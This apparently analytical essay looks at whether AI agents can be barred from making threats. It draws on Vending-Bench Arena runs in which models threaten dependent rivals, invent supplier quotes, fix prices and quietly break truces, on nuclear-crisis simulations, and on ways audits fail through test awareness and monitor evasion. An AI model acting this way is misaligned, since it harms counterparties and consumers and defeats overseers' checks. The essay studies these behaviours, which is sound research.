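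In Vending-Bench Arena, several agents run vending machines at the same location and can email each other. Customers almost always buy the cheapest drink, so price wars are common. According to the instructions reproduced in Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview, each agent has to maximise its profits relative to its competitors', and after a year only the most profitable agents keep operating while the others shut down.

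That goal makes threats more credible than they would be in ordinary business. In the worked example, an attack leaves B with −10 and A with −30. If B's only aim were to finish ahead of A, it would accept that outcome, so it could make a credible threat without committing itself in advance. A third competitor weakens this effect, because it pulls ahead of both while they hurt each other. Still, the Arena probably produces more threats than a market in which a company can do well enough in second place.

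Reports on the Arena also tend to lump different kinds of misconduct together. An agent that invents a competing quote to get a discount from a supplier is lying, and one that agrees with its competitors not to sell below a certain price is fixing prices. Both are bad, and price fixing is illegal in many countries, but neither is a threat, so a restriction on threats would not forbid them.

### A threat to cut off supplies

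The clearest threat came from an early version of Mythos Preview, which played against Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. It sold stock wholesale to a competitor until the competitor depended on it, then threatened to cut off the supply to dictate the competitor's prices. Neither of the other models did anything like this. The same version also knowingly kept a duplicate shipment that its supplier hadn't billed it for, which was dishonest but not a threat.

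The supply threat is harder to classify under the strict definition. Stopping deliveries would have cost the agent its wholesale income, but some of its competitor's customers would have moved to the agent's own machine once the competitor's was empty, so the agent might have stopped deliveries even without making a threat. The agent had also already made its competitor dependent on its supplies, through sales that no restriction on threats would have prevented, and this made the competitor's disagreement point much worse. A rule against binding threats would not have covered the threat either, because the agent had not bound itself to carry it out.

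Anthropic does not report balances, the number of runs or whether the competitor gave way, so it is unclear whether the threat benefited the model. Andon Labs never tested the final version of the model, which Anthropic regrets. Anthropic expects that version would have behaved at least modestly better, based on other tests, most of which did not combine several agents with long runs.

### Better conduct and lower earnings

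The results for Claude Opus 4.8, which Anthropic released after Mythos Preview, initially suggest that good behaviour hurts performance. Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (2026) found none of the deception or power-seeking of the earlier models, and less price-fixing. But Opus 4.8 did much worse than earlier Opus and Sonnet models in the single-player test, and lost to Opus 4.7 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 in the Arena.

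Most of the reasons for Opus 4.8's losses have little to do with scruples. It sent about thirty times as much money to fraudulent wholesalers as Opus 4.7 did and accepted supplier prices about twice as high. In one run it paid more than $9,000 for a worthless "membership". It often left its machine mostly empty, and it rewrote the same strategy document around 100 times per run. It did much better when Andon Labs lowered its reasoning setting, perhaps because its memory then filled more slowly and it forgot less, but it still trailed Opus 4.7. According to a post on X collected by Backlist, the system card for Opus 4.8 also lists weak robustness against adversarial agents as one of the model's failings.

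That last weakness matters for restrictions on threats because an agent that cannot make threats relies on being able to refuse demands, and an agent that wires money to swindlers may also give in to extortion. A developer that trains its agents to be considerate towards others could accidentally make them more trusting. Nobody has shown that this happened with Opus 4.8, but a restriction could easily hurt its adopter in this way more than the bargaining model predicts.

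Opus 4.8 also never stopped making threats. Andon Labs reports that it frequently threatened competitors with a price war if they didn't stick to the agreed prices. In one email, Opus 4.8 told a competitor that it and another agent had far deeper reserves, so the competitor would "bleed out first". This comes much closer to the definition than ordinary price competition, because the speaker expects to suffer too. But it is also partly a forecast, because when customers buy the cheapest drink, an agent whose competitor cuts its price has to follow or lose its sales, whatever it said beforehand.

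Here the threat helped the cartel. An agent that can't make threats would find it harder to punish members that break the price agreement. Its owner would lose some of the profit from price-fixing, but people who buy drinks would benefit.

The model's reasons for declining to collude were not very reassuring either. It seemed to decline to avoid being punished by the simulation, whereas the older Claude Sonnet 4.5 had written about ethics and integrity. An agent that refrains from threats only because it expects a penalty will do so only as long as someone is there to impose one.

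### GPT-5.5 and Fable 5

GPT-5.5 is the best example of a restrained model competing successfully. Lukas Petersson, a co-founder of Andon Labs, called it "basically clean" in Sources' *What happens when AI runs a store*, and it won an Arena round simply by charging less. Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* (2026) covers five Arena runs in which GPT-5.5 played against Opus 4.8 and the newer Claude Fable 5. GPT-5.5 never accepted an invitation to fix prices, while Opus 4.8 accepted some. Fable 5 was the only model to send them, and it finished last.

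This result is easy to explain without appealing to morality. When two sellers agree to charge more and customers always buy the cheapest drink, the third seller gets nearly all the business, so staying out of a cartel is most profitable when the others are in one. Refusing to make threats has no such built-in reward, and in the worked example A loses up to 10 by refusing. GPT-5.5's low prices may have protected it from one kind of threat, since a price war mostly hurts sellers who charge a lot. A purchasing agent facing sabotage can't protect itself that way.

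Fable 5 returned to some of the earlier behavior. It lied to a supplier about a cheaper quote and, as Mythos Preview had done, planned to control a competitor's prices by making the competitor dependent on it for stock. In other business simulations at Andon Labs, it formed cartels in 9 of 12 runs, compared with 4 of 12 for Opus 4.8. It also sent about six times as many emails to other agents, but even after adjusting for that, its rate of emails about coordination was more than double that of Opus 4.8.

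In one run the model wrote that price-fixing was "unethical and illegal, even in a simulation", but it later considered an agreement that could pass as "market stabilization". It refused to commit insurance fraud even when Andon Labs tried to make it. Andon Labs speculates that the model's limits depend less on how harmful an act is than on how easily others would detect it. An explicit threat is hard to hide, because its target has to hear it. If the speculation is right, competition might push such models away from open threats and towards less visible leverage, such as becoming someone's only supplier. A restriction on threats would mostly fail to cover that kind of leverage.

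### The July run

In July 2026 Andon Labs set Claude Opus 5 against OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. Reece (2026) quotes TechCrunch's account of how the competition began. All three were buying drinks at $1.50 a bottle, and Sol proposed that nobody sell for less than $2.15. The others agreed, and Sol then cut its own price to $2.14.

Each seller can earn more by breaking the price agreement, at least until the others respond. At the agreed price each bottle earns 65 cents, so three sellers sharing the customers equally each earn about 22 cents per customer. A seller who undercuts by a penny earns 64 cents from nearly every customer, about three times as much. If the others respond after one round by cutting prices until nobody earns anything, keeping the agreement is better only for a seller whose discount factor is above about 0.66. The Arena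 also ends after a year, so nobody can be punished for what they do in the last round.

The agents often broke their agreements. Andon Labs counted 11 truces broken by Opus 5 across all the runs, two by Sol and one by Kimi K3, according to TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks*. After Opus 5 dropped one agreement with Kimi K3, it said nothing about it for a week while both competitors undercut Kimi K3, according to TechFeed, a Japanese site summarising TechCrunch. These are broken promises rather than threats, but they matter to any developer that hopes for conditional restraint, because an agent that leaves a truce on prices without telling its partner might leave a truce on threats in the same way.

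Opus 5 also invented quotes from other suppliers. TechRepublic reports that it proposed or joined price-fixing schemes after recognising that they could violate the Sherman Act, the main American law against cartels. It paid customers only $8.54 in refunds over six Arena runs, despite complaints that deserved them. It set itself up as a wholesaler without being asked and offered competitors bulk discounts if they followed its retail prices.

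TechFeed describes the offer as pressure, which seems fair given who controlled the supply. But the offer is still a promise, since a competitor that turns it down is no worse off than before. It would become a threat once the competitor had no other supplier and the "discount" was the ordinary price. Mythos Preview reached that point, but Opus 5 did not, possibly because it did not have time.

Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026) reports that Opus 5 had the highest average balance, $11,182, though the figure may come from the single-player test. If it comes from Arena, then Opus 5, which broke the most truces, also earned the most money. Anthropic had reported that, in its own tests, Opus 5 had the lowest rate of deception among its recent models, so a good score in one kind of test is a weak basis for certifying an agent in another.

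### Whether restraint cost money

The rounds have different line-ups, so they are best read side by side:

| Model | Threats | Lying | Price-fixing | Arena result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Early Mythos Preview** | Threatened to cut off a dependent rival | Kept goods it hadn't paid for | Dictating a rival's prices | No balance in the system card |
| **Opus 4.8** | Frequent threats of price wars | None found | Yes, but less than earlier models | Lost to GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7 |
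| **GPT-5.5** | None reported | "Basically clean" | Refused every invitation | Beat Opus 4.8 and, later, Fable 5 |
| **Fable 5** | Planned to make a rival dependent | Lied to a supplier | The only one to start cartels | Behind GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8 |
| **Opus 5** | Discounts tied to its retail prices | Invented quotes | Yes, and broke 11 truces | Possibly the highest balance |

Restraint did not consistently hurt performance in these results. The most restrained model twice beat less scrupulous ones, while Opus 4.8, whose conduct had improved, lost apparently through incompetence. Opus 5 may have benefited from bad conduct, but it is also newer and more capable, and it might have won honestly.

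There are too few runs to detect small effects anyway. If two equally good agents play five times, one or the other will finish ahead in all five about one time in sixteen. Balances also vary a lot over a few runs. Opus 4.8's $9,000 membership lowers an average over five runs by $1,800, which is more than a fifth of what Opus 4.6 earned in a year. Even if Fable 5 and Opus 4.8 were equally inclined to collude, a gap as large as the one between Fable 5's 9 cartels in 12 runs and Opus 4.8's 4 would appear, in one direction or the other, about one time in ten.

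More runs would shrink these errors but would not separate the effects of restraint from those of skill. A better experiment would enter several copies of the same model, with only some able to make threats, and compare what they earn. The agents would also need a way to commit to carrying out their threats. Agents in the Arena had no way to do this, so they could abandon any threat they made.

### Simulated nuclear crises

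The games that come closest to showing exploitation involve states. In *AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026), language models played the leaders of two nuclear-armed powers in 21 games. GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash each played six games against each of the others and one against a copy of itself. On every turn, both leaders announced an intention and then chose an action without seeing the other's choice. The action did not have to match the announcement. The 30 possible actions ranged from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war. Sometimes an accident replaced a chosen action with a more violent one, and only the side that had the accident knew.

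Threats usually failed to make the other side back down. Opponents de-escalated after only 25% of the 268 actions at the nuclear level, which included alerts and warnings as well as strikes, and after 18% of those that involved using tactical weapons. The threats that worked came mostly from leaders who had already shown that they would follow through. No model chose any of the eight options that involved a concession, and the mildest choice any of them made was to return to the starting line.

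In the worked example, B shouldn't lock in a threat if the chance of refusal is above one in seven. Payne's models refused about three times in four, so by that measure threats would be a very bad choice. The comparison is loose, because refusing to de-escalate for one turn isn't the same as letting talks collapse, and a locked threat might frighten an opponent more than the threats Payne's models faced. But Payne's figure is one of the few available for how AI agents respond to threats from other AI agents, and it suggests that talks would often break down.

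Escalation still won games. GPT-5.2 generally showed restraint in games without a deadline, and it lost all four of those it played against other models. It made nuclear gestures but didn't follow through on them, and Claude's private notes described it as a systematic bluffer. Opponents treated its stated restraint as credible and pushed harder because of it. GPT-5.2 had more nuclear weapons than its opponents in these games, but this didn't help because they didn't expect it to use them.

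This is uncomfortably similar to the position of an agent that everyone knows cannot make threats. Payne concludes that credible restraint invites aggression. There are two reasons not to apply this conclusion directly to a restriction on threats. First, GPT-5.2 restrained itself in much more than threats. It also held back in the conventional fighting and kept predicting that opponents would be milder than they were, whereas a restricted agent could defend its territory as hard as any other. Second, GPT-5.2 never adopted a visible policy of not giving in, which is the main protection a developer could offer.

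When two copies of GPT-5.2 played each other, the game lasted the full 40 turns and neither went beyond nuclear signalling, although one side slowly lost territory. Two copies of Claude were using nuclear weapons by turn 4, and their game was over by turn 7. Each treated the other's threats as credible and escalated faster as a result. These results match the table in the worked example, but there was only one game for each pair of copies.

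Setting a fixed last turn reversed GPT-5.2's record. It won six of these games and lost two, and it crossed the threshold for tactical nuclear use in all of them. In one game it spent 18 turns building a reputation for restraint, then launched a large nuclear attack on turn 19, which the simulation's accident rule turned into all-out war. Payne suspects that the model's usual caution came from training on human ratings, which reward harmless-sounding answers, and that such training raises the threshold for aggression but doesn't rule it out, though he can't confirm this from outside OpenAI.

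If he is right, training an agent to be disinclined to threaten is a poor substitute for a restriction. An agent that holds back until it is about to lose will make its threats at the worst time, when the other side has stopped expecting them. Developers would need to prevent the agent from making the commitment, for instance by denying it any tool that could lock in a payment.

The sample is again small, and a split as lopsided as 0–4 and 6–2 would still happen about 6% of the time if deadlines had made no difference. Payne also points out that deadlines came with particular scenarios, so their effects are hard to separate. The instructions also encouraged aggression. Some told a leader that the opportunity might not come again, and the briefing for one of the two leaders described him as unpredictable.

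The scoring may be the largest problem with Payne's simulations. Every game ended with a winner, and a model could win by nuclear knockout on the last turn, whereas in a real nuclear exchange both states would lose. Leaving out that outcome makes escalation look better than it is. The simulations are therefore better evidence of how a restrained agent's opponents behave than of whether states would benefit from copying those opponents. The opponents may not be typical of human governments either. In earlier work that Payne summarises, Lamparth and colleagues (2024) found language models significantly more aggressive than national security experts in a simulated crisis between the United States and China.

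### What spreads when winners are copied

A single game can show that a restrained agent loses, but the displacement test concerns what customers and developers do afterwards. Some experiments model this by letting successful agents multiply.

In 2025, Payne and a colleague ran evolutionary tournaments of the prisoner's dilemma in which language models made nearly 32,000 decisions. As Payne describes them, Google's models exploited cooperative opponents and retaliated against those that cheated, while OpenAI's kept cooperating even where doing so was disastrous. Anthropic's adjusted to whoever they were playing. The success of Anthropic's models is consistent with conditional restraint being effective, and that strategy also did best in Han and colleagues' model of safety promises.

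*Cultural Evolution of Cooperation among LLM Agents* (Vallinder and Hughes, 2024) describes an experiment with models that are now long out of date. Agents took turns deciding how much to give away, the recipient got double the amount, and donors could see how recipients had recently treated others. After each generation, the more successful agents survived and newcomers learned from their strategies. Groups of Claude 3.5 Sonnet agents scored much higher than groups of Gemini 1.5 Flash, which did better than groups of GPT-4o. Results for the same model also varied a good deal between runs.

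Agents could then spend some of their own resources to take resources away from others. Claude's groups used this to cooperate even more, while the other two models failed to benefit. A ban on every conditional harm would remove this kind of punishment, so the experiment gives some support to exempting retaliation. However, each group contained only one model, so no model could displace another, and a group of copies that cooperate well with each other could still be exploited by a newcomer.

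In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) used the reactions of simulated audiences to train small language models to write sales pitches, election messages and social media posts. The models got better at winning over these audiences but became less honest, even though they were instructed to stay truthful. A 6.3% rise in sales came with a 14% rise in deceptive marketing, and a 4.9% gain in vote share came with 22.3% more disinformation.

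El and Zou measured lying, but threats may be even easier to reinforce, because the person giving feedback sees a better contract and none of the harm. A company that kept retraining its agent on the deals that went best could end up with an agent that threatens people, even if the company never asked for that.

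## Whether outsiders can check that an agent will not threaten

If a company's agent learns to threaten people without being asked, the company may not know that it has broken a restriction, and its rivals and customers know even less. Inspectors can search for a banned missile because it is a physical object, but a threat consists of a statement and a reason to believe it, both of which are easy to disguise.

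The first chip company's agent could announce the sabotage outright. It could also hint at it by remarking that freight tends to run short in spring, or by giving a friendly warning about the market. The other side will understand the hint if it knows who has been booking the ships. The owner could get such threats made without changing the model that the developer restricted. The owner could use the prompt, the instructions an agent reads before a conversation, to tell the agent to drop such hints, or put the model inside a wrapper, ordinary software that releases the payment after a refusal. The owner could also lock the payment personally and have a restricted agent pass on the news.

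It is easier to check whether an agent can bind itself to carrying out a threat than whether it will make one in words. Chan, Wei and colleagues point out in *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (2025) that when a commitment exists only in an agent's weights, the numbers that determine a model's behaviour, the user can shut the agent down. Someone making a serious threat will therefore put the commitment elsewhere, such as in a smart contract that the target can read. An inspector could check whether the agent has any tool that locks payments. This could work for a narrow purchasing agent, but it works badly for a general assistant, because honest deals also use locked deposits and an agent that writes and runs code can build its own locking tool.

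### Testing how an agent behaves

The obvious check is to put the agent in negotiations where a threat would help it and see whether it makes one. Suppose an evaluator runs 300 of these negotiations and sees no threats. An agent that threatened 1% of the time would get through all 300 without a threat only about one time in twenty, so the true rate is probably below 1%. But an agent that handles a million negotiations a year could still make thousands of threats.

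The calculation also assumes that the agent behaves the same way in tests as in real use. Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026), in *EvalDetectBench*, showed 12 models a mixture of test transcripts and real conversations and asked which were which. The models scored between 0.76 and 0.89 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect separation. Among closed models, the newest from each company did best. A model that recognises a test may behave well because it is being watched, or badly because its actions in a simulation have no consequences.

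Researchers disagree about how much a model's awareness of being tested affects its behaviour. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) summarises experiments in which strengthening or weakening this awareness changed models' safety-related behaviour, though the size and direction of the effect varied between models. It also cites work on open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, in which adding or removing explicit remarks about being tested had at most small effects on the answers. Much of the harm to a ban on threats comes from the doubt itself, because a rival who suspects that an agent behaves differently in tests has no reason to trust a good result.

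It is especially hard to test whether an agent will make high-stakes threats. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (2026), from Britain's AI Security Institute, notes that many of the risks it tests for arise only in tasks that nobody is likely to give models today, so a model could reasonably suspect a test. This clearly applies to an agent managing a nuclear crisis, but less to one buying chips. A regulator could send undisclosed test buyers into real markets, as retailers do with mystery shoppers. These would catch agents that threaten everybody but miss an agent that saves its threats for large targets, because an inspector can't easily pass for a major electronics company.

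According to *When the Evaluator Becomes the Evaluated*, a critical essay, Apollo Research could not get meaningful results from its tests of Claude Opus 4.6 because the model was too aware of being tested.

### Reading the rules and the model

Developers can publish the rules they train a model to follow. *Demonstrating Restraint* suggests that the United States could have respect for other countries' sovereignty written into such documents, with a public procedure for changing them and an audit whenever someone removes the guarantee. A developer could do the same with a rule against threats. Publishing the rule would prove little about the agent, because training doesn't always produce the behaviour a document describes. It would help mainly by settling what counts as a breach, so that a company that receives a "friendly warning" can cite the rule. An auditor with access to the training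 process could also look for rewards that conflict with the rule, such as rewarding an agent only for winning contracts.

Interpretability, the study of a model's internal workings, offers a more direct check. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) reports that all six models it examined distinguish internally between tests and real use. According to Kaplan's *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026), Hua and colleagues (2025) trained a model to behave differently when it recognised a test, then adjusted its internal activity so that it behaved in the test as it did with real users. If this worked reliably on commercial agents, evaluators could suppress the suspicion of being tested that makes an agent's results unreliable.

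Readings of a model's internals might also help to tell a threat from a clumsy remark. Anthropic reports that when Claude Mythos 5 took reckless actions in pursuit of a user's goal, interpretability analyses indicated that the model was aware the actions were transgressive. But companies seldom give outsiders the access that such analyses need. *Commitment and credibility in multipolar AI scenarios* argues that even with access, being able to interpret an agent's decisions doesn't mean being able to verify them in a particular negotiation, especially when the agent is more capable than the inspector. The essay suggests that rivals could jointly build a much more powerful system to check everyone's commitments, though the gains might not always cover the cost. It also isn't clear that the system would be powerful enough, since humans are far more capable than salamanders and still can't predict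 a salamander's next move from a snapshot of its brain.

Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, and an inspector could search it for plans to threaten. *Propensity Inference* (2026) often had only summaries of the reasoning or none at all, which shows that outsiders are far from being able to do this routinely. The reasoning may also be getting less informative. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that Astra has more control over its written reasoning than its predecessor and is less likely to put incriminating information in it. Astra sometimes evaded its monitors when OpenAI told it to.

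### Whether the deployed agent is the one that passed

An audit covers one version of a model, and developers often update models without changing their names. Kirgis and colleagues (2026), whom Kaplan cites, tested ChatGPT-5 twice, two months apart, and found that the balance of harmful to helpful behaviour in long conversations had reversed.

A developer can publish a cryptographic fingerprint of the audited weights, a short code that would change if the weights did, but this doesn't show that the developer's servers are running those weights. An auditor could recompute a sample of logged answers with the audited weights and look for mismatches. As with the test negotiations, a random sample of 300 would probably expose a developer that uses a different model for 1% of requests. It would almost certainly miss a developer that switches models for a single crucial negotiation among a million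 requests. Chips with built-in limits on what they run might eventually do better, but *Demonstrating Restraint* cites an estimate that one such technology could take several years to develop.

The same weights can also behave differently under different settings. Kaplan trained two small open models on medical advice, varying the share that was subtly harmful. When the one model that could reason before answering did so, its answers looked no worse than those of a model trained on correct advice until the harmful share reached 90%. With reasoning off, its behaviour worsened steadily as the share rose, and so did readings of its internal state. An auditor who tested only the default setting would therefore have passed a model that had already changed, and customers often turn reasoning down to save money. Kaplan induced the change deliberately, and none of the tests involved threats, but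 an audit of threat-making would need to cover every setting a customer can choose.

### Open weights

If a developer publishes a model's weights, anyone can train the model further on their own examples, at a small fraction of the cost of building it. *Demonstrating Restraint* notes that people with access to the weights can cheaply undo the training that makes a model refuse requests. People can also weaken a model's safety training by accident. Kaplan cites Qi and colleagues (2024), who found that training on entirely harmless data can have this effect.

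Any user can change a restriction trained into an open model, and the developer can't recall the copies. Withholding tools does even less, because users supply their own. Developers could keep either restriction fairly easily under commercial pressure, since customers who want to make threats can get around it without switching to a rival. A fingerprint of the original weights would prove only that the developer had good intentions.

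### Identities, logs and complaints

Since outsiders can't inspect every copy, they may do better to watch how agents treat the people they deal with. Chan and colleagues propose linking each agent to a person or company that can answer for it, as a licence plate links a car to its owner. A trusted intermediary could hold the name and release it only when needed. An agent could also carry a certificate listing the tools it can use and a record of which actions its user approved, which would help show whether a threat was the owner's idea.

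Counterparties could refuse to negotiate with agents that lack such a certificate. This would give even an owner running a modified open model a reason to accept some checking, provided the certifier does check. Chan and colleagues describe TRUSTe, a company that certified websites' privacy policies, often without checking anything. One study found that the sites it certified were less trustworthy than those it did not. A certificate against threats could likewise attract owners whose agents are more likely to make them.

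Complaints can cover agents that run on their owners' computers, where no intermediary can monitor them, because the target of a threat has its own copy of the conversation and can report it. But a report about an anonymous agent may lead nowhere, people can flood the system with false reports, and a company that gave in to a threat may not want anyone to know. Logs also work best on explicit threats. If an agent mentions a freight shortage, the transcript proves very little without the shipping records.

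### Evaluators inside companies

An evaluator working inside a company could see most of what outsiders can't, such as unsummarised reasoning, internal readings, unreleased versions and the instructions given to the model. The evaluator could also see the results of the company's own monitoring. OpenAI monitors every use of Astra in which the model operates tools, so a monitor that looked for threats could flag one soon after the agent made it.

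Outsiders have begun to review companies' claims. METR (2026), a research organisation that evaluates AI models, reviewed Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6. One of Anthropic's claims was that the model was very unlikely to be capable of hiding misaligned goals from the company's assessment. Such a review offers more than a published policy because it tests the company's argument and evidence, but it depends on what the company shares.

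Even an evaluator with full access would have trouble proving that an agent will not threaten. OpenAI cautions that observing no failures in its alignment tests does not establish that Astra is reliable across settings. An evaluator inside one company also cannot see what competitors are doing or what customers build around the company's models. The evaluator's most useful finding would probably be narrow, for instance that this version has no access to locked payments and that nobody has changed this since the last visit.

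### Restraint between states

Governments rarely let rivals' inspectors inside their AI programmes. *Demonstrating Restraint*, by Patell and Guest, asks how the United States could still reassure its adversaries if it alone obtained AI powerful enough to dominate them. An adversary that expects the United States to gain this advantage might attack first. Patell and Guest want the United States to show that it would not use the advantage to threaten other countries' survival, which is a narrower promise than never making threats with AI.

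The difficult case is when the adversary is certain that only the United States will get this capability. In Patell and Guest's model, a public pledge keeps the peace if the country would lose more by breaking it than it could gain by dominating its rival. Damage to its reputation is unlikely to outweigh gains that large. Spending heavily in advance to show good intentions doesn't help either, because an aggressive government would spend just as much to avoid being attacked before it was ready. Intentions can also change under the next government or once a country gains power. They conclude that credible restraint would be difficult in this case, though a combination of many policies and technical breakthroughs might achieve it.

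They also consider removing the capability. The adversary would then have to believe that the AI systems it knows about can't be used against it, and that there are no secret ones. It would also need assurance that a restricted system won't help to build an unrestricted successor. One of their more speculative ideas is to keep American AI chips in another jurisdiction, where the United States could use them remotely and the host could seize them if the United States broke its word.

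Restraint is much more feasible when the adversary is unsure whether such an advantage is possible, whether the United States is on track to get one, and whether it would abuse it. Under the paper's payoffs, a country that thinks being dominated would be ten times as bad as a war does better to attack first only when it puts the chance of being dominated above 10%. If it is certain that the United States will get the advantage, it does better to hold back only if it puts the chance of abuse below 10%. If it sees a 50% chance that the advantage is possible, and a 50% chance that the United States would get it if so, it does better to hold back as long as it puts the chance of abuse below 40%.

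Inspectors who confirm that a country has no threatening agents may also learn how far ahead it is, which would remove the doubt that was keeping its rival calm. Similarly, Patell and Guest warn that tighter public oversight of secret AI weapons programmes could suggest that new weapons are on the way.

Most proposals for checking agreements between states also aren't designed to detect threats. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) describes more than 20 mechanisms in six layers, all aimed at large-scale development and deployment, and acknowledges that some checks would miss deployments that aren't public. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, think that physical inspections of data centres can often substitute for technology that isn't ready. Inspectors can find a building full of chips, but a government needs only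 a few computers to run an agent that makes a threat.

### Which breaches would come to light

| Breach | Who would notice | How soon |
|---|---|---|
| Agent makes an open threat backed by a visible lock | The target | At once, but others learn only if the target reports it |
| Agent hints or "warns" | The target, perhaps | At once, though it may never be able to prove it |
| Owner locks the payment and the agent passes on the news | The target | At once, but it may not count as the agent's breach |
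| Developer quietly changes the model | An evaluator inside the company | Days or weeks, against months for outsiders who keep retesting |
| Customer alters the prompt or retrains an open model | Usually nobody | When the agent first makes a threat |
| State keeps a secret system in reserve | Perhaps a foreign intelligence service | Possibly not until the state uses it |

The timings are rough estimates. As in the repeated game, two companies that deal with each other every year could enforce a ban on open threats without inspectors. In a market of strangers, traders would need a way to identify each other and somewhere to report threats.

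Hidden abilities are much harder to police, and they matter most between states. If a government learns of a rival's secret system only when the rival uses it to make a threat, it detects the breach immediately but may have little choice except to give way or fight.

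## How AI developers' voluntary limits have fared under competition

No large developer has yet promised to ship only agents that cannot make binding threats, so nobody knows how such a promise would fare in the market. But developers competing with companies that had promised less have made other promises, on weapons, surveillance and the pace of development, that could lose them customers or slow them down. These give some idea of what a developer does when a limit starts to put it at a disadvantage.

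### Pledges that developers loosened

In June 2018, after employees protested against a Pentagon contract for analysing drone footage, Google published AI principles that listed things it would not build, including weapons and any surveillance tools that violated international norms. In February 2025, it replaced the list with a more general promise of human oversight and respect for international law. In a blog post about the change, Demis Hassabis, who runs Google's AI laboratory, and James Manyika, a senior executive, cited a global competition for leadership in AI and argued that democracies should lead. They were writing about countries and didn't claim that any company had gained from Google's restraint.

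In April 2025, OpenAI loosened its limits in a different way, by adding a clause to its Preparedness Framework, the policy that sets safeguards for dangerous capabilities. The clause lets OpenAI adjust its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI promises first to confirm that the risks have changed, announce the adjustment publicly, and check that it doesn't meaningfully increase the risk of severe harm.

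This resembles conditional restraint, the strategy that came to dominate in Han and colleagues' model. The promise to announce any change helps, because rivals would learn of it at once. But OpenAI decides for itself whether a rival's safeguards are comparable, and one careless rival is enough to trigger the clause. If each of five rivals independently had a 10% chance of releasing such a system in a given year, the chance that at least one would do so would be 41%. If several developers adopt similar clauses, one company's adjustment could also give others a reason to adjust.

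Anthropic went further in February 2026, when it rewrote its Responsible Scaling Policy and dropped a promise, in place since 2023, to pause if its models became more dangerous than its safeguards could handle. According to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026), the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. The rule now depends on what rivals do, much as in the race model of Armstrong and colleagues, where the leader is cautious only when it is well ahead.

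A few months later Anthropic offered a conditional version of the old promise. According to Felstead's *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* (2026), the company wrote that it expected to slow down or pause if other developers at or near the frontier verifiably did so too. It argued that pausing alone "would change who the front-runner is" without giving the world a better way to decide what to do. Felstead contrasts this with the Future of Life Institute's 2023 open letter, which asked every laboratory to pause for six months. Tens of thousands of people signed it, but no laboratory paused.

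All three companies moved towards weaker promises, or ones that bind them only if others are bound too, and all three mentioned competition. This is weaker evidence that competition erodes limits than it seems, because a company that wants to drop a limit for its own reasons would rather blame its rivals. None of the three showed that it had lost customers because of the limit. People also notice broken pledges more than kept ones, so a count of abandoned pledges will overstate how often pledges fail.

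### Anthropic and the Pentagon

Anthropic's dispute with the US Department of Defense, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, shows much more clearly what a developer can lose by keeping a limit. American defence and intelligence agencies had used Anthropic's Claude models since 2024, and in July 2025 the company won an agreement with the department worth up to $200 million over two years. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) describes what happened next.

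Anthropic's terms for the Defense Department had always ruled out mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. These limits were purely contractual, since Anthropic could not enforce them technically or see how the department used Claude. In autumn 2025 the department asked Anthropic to drop all its restrictions and allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of them but kept these two. It thought Claude was too unreliable for autonomous weapons and that existing law had not anticipated the surveillance AI makes possible. In January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered officials to include the same wording in every contract for AI services, so Anthropic's rivals faced the same demand.

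At a meeting on 24 February, Hegseth said the department had many other vendors who had never raised such concerns. He gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to agree, or he would designate it a supply chain risk and stop it from working with the department, anyone affiliated with the department, or any other agency. He also raised the possibility of using the Defense Production Act to force Anthropic to supply Claude without the restrictions.

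Buying from someone else would have left Anthropic at its disagreement point, like the second chip company if talks fail. Hegseth went well beyond that on 27 February, when he announced that military contractors were barred from any commercial activity with Anthropic, including work unrelated to the military. His decision also hurt the department, which had to replace a system whose capabilities he had called "exquisite". The ultimatum therefore comes close to a threat in the strict sense. However, carrying it out may not have gone against the department's interests. The court found that the government wanted to make a public example of Anthropic, and a customer that deals with many suppliers can gain from doing so. Baumann had the same worry about threateners with many targets.

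Anthropic refused, and its chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that it could not "in good conscience" agree. President Trump then ordered every federal agency to stop using its products. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* reports that Anthropic gave evidence of possible cancellations worth hundreds of millions or billions of dollars. The original agreement was worth at most $200 million. In the bargaining model, a lone adopter's losses are worst when the threat is far larger than the deal, as it was here.

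Each side accused the other of coercion. Trump and Hegseth both wrote that Anthropic was trying to "strong-arm" the military. But Amodei had repeatedly offered to help the department move to another supplier, so Anthropic was refusing to sell on certain terms. The talks continued after the department carried out its threat. On 4 March, a day after Hegseth signed the formal designation, one of his under secretaries emailed Amodei that "we are very close here".

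### Whether a rival undercut Anthropic

OpenAI announced its own deal with the department within hours of the deadline. Earlier that day, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had said he shared Anthropic's limits (Bond and Brumfiel, 2026, *OpenAI says it shares Anthropic's 'red lines' over military AI use*). Fortune (2026) reported that the department was willing to write OpenAI's red lines into the contract, including bans on autonomous weapons and domestic mass surveillance. Altman asked the department to offer the same terms to every AI company.

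The contract language in OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* permits "all lawful purposes", close to the wording that Anthropic had refused. OpenAI says it protects its red lines by running its models only in the cloud, with safeguards it operates, so it can check for itself whether the department has crossed a line. Amodei called the arrangement "safety theater" in a memo to employees, and The Decoder thought the wording left the department plenty of room.

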